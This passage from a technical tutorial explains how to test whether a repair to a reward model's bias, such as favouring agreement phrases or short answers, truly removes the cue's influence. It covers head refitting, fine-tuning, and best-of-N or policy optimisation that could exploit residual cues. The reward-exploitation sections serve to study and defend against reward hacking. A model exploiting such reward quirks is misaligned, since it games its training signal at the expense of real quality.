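The lens didn't show the change because it can't detect the first coordinate until the last layers turn it into reward. Attention could still be delivering the cue, with something else cancelling it before layer 24. To check this, the evaluator adds up what each attention head and MLP block in layers 13 to 24 writes along the first coordinate. The heads that used to write 1 unit now write 0.15, and no component writes an opposing amount, so the verdict is a routing change.

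### Wording the verdict

A verdict should state the cue, the positions and layers tested, and the share of the fix in each direction. For the invented case, it could read: "For responses that open with a phrase of agreement, the repair works mainly by reducing what attention carries to the last token between layers 13 and 24. The model encodes the phrase almost as before, and the new head contributes about 0.1 of the 1.8 points. We did not test agreement later in the response."

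When the result is mixed, it is better to report the numbers than to credit only the network or only the head: "The repaired network alone closes 55% of the gap and the repaired head alone closes 60%. Restoring the original network undoes 40% of the fix, and restoring the original head undoes 45%." These figures show that the two changes overlap and that neither is the whole explanation.

An undecided verdict should still state what the evidence rules out. A verdict on length might read, "The repair did not come from a change to the head, and the last eight layers contribute less than 10% of it. We could not separate encoding from routing because length has no fixed position." If the interval for a share runs from 20% to 80%, the verdict should report the interval and leave the location of the change undecided.

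### A comparison model that never had the bias

After finding where a fix acts, the evaluator still has to test how easily the cue's influence can return. They can do this by retraining the head to reward the cue, fine-tuning the whole reward model on unrelated data, or optimising responses against the repaired reward.

Each test needs a comparison model that never had the bias. The evaluator can train one from the same base language model on preference data in which the cue is equally common in preferred and rejected responses. The reference models used so far can't serve this purpose because they all started from the biased original. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) makes this kind of comparison for language models by plotting the relearning curves of its treated models beside that of a "gold standard" model trained on filtered data.

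A model trained this way may differ from the original in more than the cue. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, 2026) constructs a simple problem in which a model retrained without an arbitrarily small share of the data learns a feature that the full-data model never learned. The evaluator should therefore train several comparison models with different random seeds and expect their results to vary.

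### Refitting the head

In the first test, the evaluator freezes the repaired network except for its head, then trains the head on a few pairs of equally good responses in which the cued one is labelled as preferred. The evaluator tries 1, 2, 4, 8 and more pairs, with perhaps 20 random draws of each size, and records how many pairs it takes to restore half of the old gap on held-out prompts.

The first gradient step shows what this measures. Let dᵢ be the cue's shift in the final representation for training pair i, and let d be the shift for a test pair. With step size η, training on pair i changes the test pair's cue gap by

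η · [1 − σ(w·dᵢ)] · (dᵢ·d)

If the shift is the same vector in every pair, dᵢ·d is its squared length. A repair that shortens the shift to an eighth of its length therefore makes the gap return about 64 times more slowly in the first step. A head change leaves the shift at full length, so the gap can return quickly.

Dolgova and colleagues prove a general version of this. Take two models that give identical outputs on N inputs, update each model's head by one step on input i, and let Fᵢ and F′ᵢ be their new outputs on all N inputs. If gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output, then

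Σᵢ ‖Fᵢ − F′ᵢ‖² / (η²‖gᵢ‖²) = ‖ΦΦᵀ − Φ′Φ′ᵀ‖²

where the rows of Φ and Φ′ are the two models' final representations. ΦΦᵀ is the table of dot products between inputs that CKA also uses, before centring. Two reward models can thus agree on every score and still diverge after one update to their heads.

To test this on trained networks, Dolgova and colleagues used eight unlearning methods to remove 20% of an image classifier's training data, then fitted new heads on half of the removed images. The more a model's features differed from those of a retrained model, the more its accuracy on the removed images differed too. This accuracy gap shrank when they restored missing features and removed extra ones, but it shrank less when the features they added were random.

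In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) show why the comparison model is essential. They made image classifiers forget one class and then retrained only the head, without real images. For training data, they sampled random vectors in the head's input space and labelled those it classified with the least confidence as the forgotten class. The table gives the average accuracy on the forgotten class in CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes.

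| Model | Before refitting | After refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the class | 0.0% | 32.7% |
| Fine-tuned on the other classes | 0.0% | 32.0% |
| SCRUB (unlearning method) | 0.0% | 33.2% |
| DELETE (unlearning method) | 0.0% | 95.2% |
| Bad Teacher (unlearning method) | 1.1% | 96.2% |

The model that had never seen the class improved by as much as the SCRUB model, so the SCRUB model's rise from zero to 33% doesn't show that SCRUB had only hidden the class. Only the last two results suggest that something specific to the class survived. Dehghani and colleagues therefore report recoverability as the difference from the retrained model. For a reward model, the corresponding comparison is how many more pairs the model without the bias needs to reach the same gap.

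### Reviving an old capability

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this kind on transformers in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They trained small models to count certain letters in a string and then fine-tuned them to count a different letter. In some settings, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the old ability. They concluded that fine-tuning usually adds a "wrapper", a small local change on top of a capability that stays largely intact.

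Retraining the fine-tuned models on the old task restored the old ability within 100 to 1,000 steps when pretraining had included plenty of practice with the new letter, and in about 3,000 steps when it had included almost none. A control model that had never learned the old task needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate, so the old training gave only a modest advantage to models with almost no such practice.

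In a more realistic experiment, Jain and colleagues fine-tuned small story-writing models to stop using plot twists and then trained them to use twists again. The table shows the share of stories with a twist for two of the fine-tuning methods and for a control model pretrained on stories without twists.

| Model | At the start | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
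| Filtered data | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Filtered data with randomisation | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Pretrained without twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The second and third rows are the fairest comparison because both models start at 12%. The fine-tuned model was well ahead after 30 steps, which suggests that something useful had survived, but the control caught up by step 3,000. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each may be based on as few as 16 stories.

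### Why a quick return is not proof

A gap that returns quickly may depend on a different feature from the original. In the invented case, the repaired model's last token still carries the second coordinate, which the original's last layers ignored. If those layers pass it on to the final representation, a new head could use it to reward the cue again, even though the feature behind the original bias no longer reaches it. The squared length of the shift at layer 24 is 4.0 in the repaired model and 5.0 in the original, so the gap could return almost as fast as if nothing had changed. Repeating the patches after the gap has returned would show whether the cue takes its old path.

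The training pairs also teach the reward model to favour the cue. A phrase like "I agree with you" is easy to detect, and any pretrained language model probably represents agreement in some form. Even a reward model that never favoured agreement could therefore learn to favour it from a few pairs.

The speed of recovery also depends on factors unrelated to the repair. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) derives that the number of steps needed to recover a given share of a change along one direction is inversely proportional to the variance of the activations along that direction. A direction with a hundredth of the variance takes about 100 times as many steps, so an intact but low-variance feature can return slowly. The learning rate matters too. In *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025), lowering it from 0.00001 to 0.000001 nearly stopped forgotten knowledge from returning.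 The evaluator should therefore try several learning rates and use the same ones for every model.

A large change inside the network doesn't guarantee a durable fix either. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) tested 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B after unlearning. Versions that had changed more internally on the forgotten material tended to regain more accuracy (rank correlation 0.65). This correlation is partly trivial, because versions that had barely changed had little to regain. Others regained little because unlearning had damaged the whole model.

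### Fine-tuning on unrelated data

The second test is to keep training the whole reward model on preference data that don't involve the cue, and to measure the cue gap and the quality gap every few dozen steps. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes the equivalent setup for language models, where the new data must not overlap with the content that might return. A retrained model shouldn't recover that content under the same training.

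Further training may change the gap in any model, repaired or not, as it did when Gupta and colleagues trained their original and fixed models on harmless data. The direction of the change is hard to predict. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta and colleagues found that ordinary tuning made four of six language models significantly less likely to follow misleading cues, but raised OLMo-2's rate from 33% to 43%. The evaluator should therefore subtract the change in the comparison model before concluding from a wider gap that the cue has returned.

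Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, show how much recovery depends on the retraining data. They made the language model Yi-6B forget sets of text, then briefly fine-tuned it on the forgotten text, on text it was meant to keep, or on unrelated text. Retraining on the forgotten text restored performance fastest. After 100 unlearning requests at a low learning rate, accuracy on the forgotten text had fallen from 78.9% to 9.1%, and retraining on that text raised it to 80.0%. At a learning rate six times higher, accuracy fell to zero and recovered only to 2.1%, but accuracy on the text to be kept also stayed below 2%. That failure to recover reflects a ruined model, so the quality gap has to be measured alongside the cue gap.

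In one case, Xu and colleagues report forgetting that seemed targeted and lasting. Accuracy on the forgotten text fell to 27.8% and rose only to 31.5% after training on unrelated text. But accuracy on the text to be kept also dropped, from 65.5% to 51.4%, and they did not retrain this version on the forgotten text, which was the most effective way to restore accuracy in other cases. They also had no retrained comparison model, so we can't tell from their results how much the models recovered and how much they learned anew. Some models ended up above their original accuracy, at up to 83.8%, which suggests that some of the gain came from new learning.

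### Optimising against the repaired reward

The third test leaves the reward model unchanged and looks for responses that exploit it. In best-of-N selection, the original, repaired and comparison reward models each select the response they score highest from the same N responses to a prompt, with N rising from 1 to, say, 64. If the cue is unrelated to quality and doesn't affect the repaired model's scores, the share of selected responses with the cue stays the same as N grows. In practice the cue and quality may be related, so the test is whether the share rises faster under the repaired model than under the comparison model.

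Selection can reveal failures that average scores hide. When *Reward Bias Substitution* used selection to test the correction that adjusts scores for length, the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate got worse with two of the five reward models and better with two others. On school mathematics problems, one model's choices became 3.6 percentage points less accurate. Fein and colleagues' nulling did better, still improving the chosen responses with four of the five models.

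Training a language model against the reward is a harder test, because the model can learn to produce responses that would never appear in a pool of 64. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) ran this test with a frozen scoring model that favoured short answers. Subtracting an estimated length effect from its scores weakened the correlation between score and length among correct answers from −0.58 to −0.26. Among incorrect answers the correlation changed from −0.32 to +0.22, so the corrected score favoured longer wrong answers. Across four training runs, as the correction increased from none to full, response length changed by −35.2%, −4.2%, +12.8% and +33.6%. The full correction replaced a bias toward short answers with an almost equally strong bias toward long ones.

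That correction acted on the score, so the experiment isn't evidence about a repaired network's features. But a fine-tuned reward model can overshoot in the same way, especially if its repair data always put the cue in the worse response, so the evaluator should watch for a steady fall in the cue as well as a rise. The reward model's weights don't change during selection or policy training, so if the cue comes back, the repair must have missed the responses that contain it from the start. Turning some of those responses into new cue pairs and repeating the patches would show where in the network the cue still affects the score.
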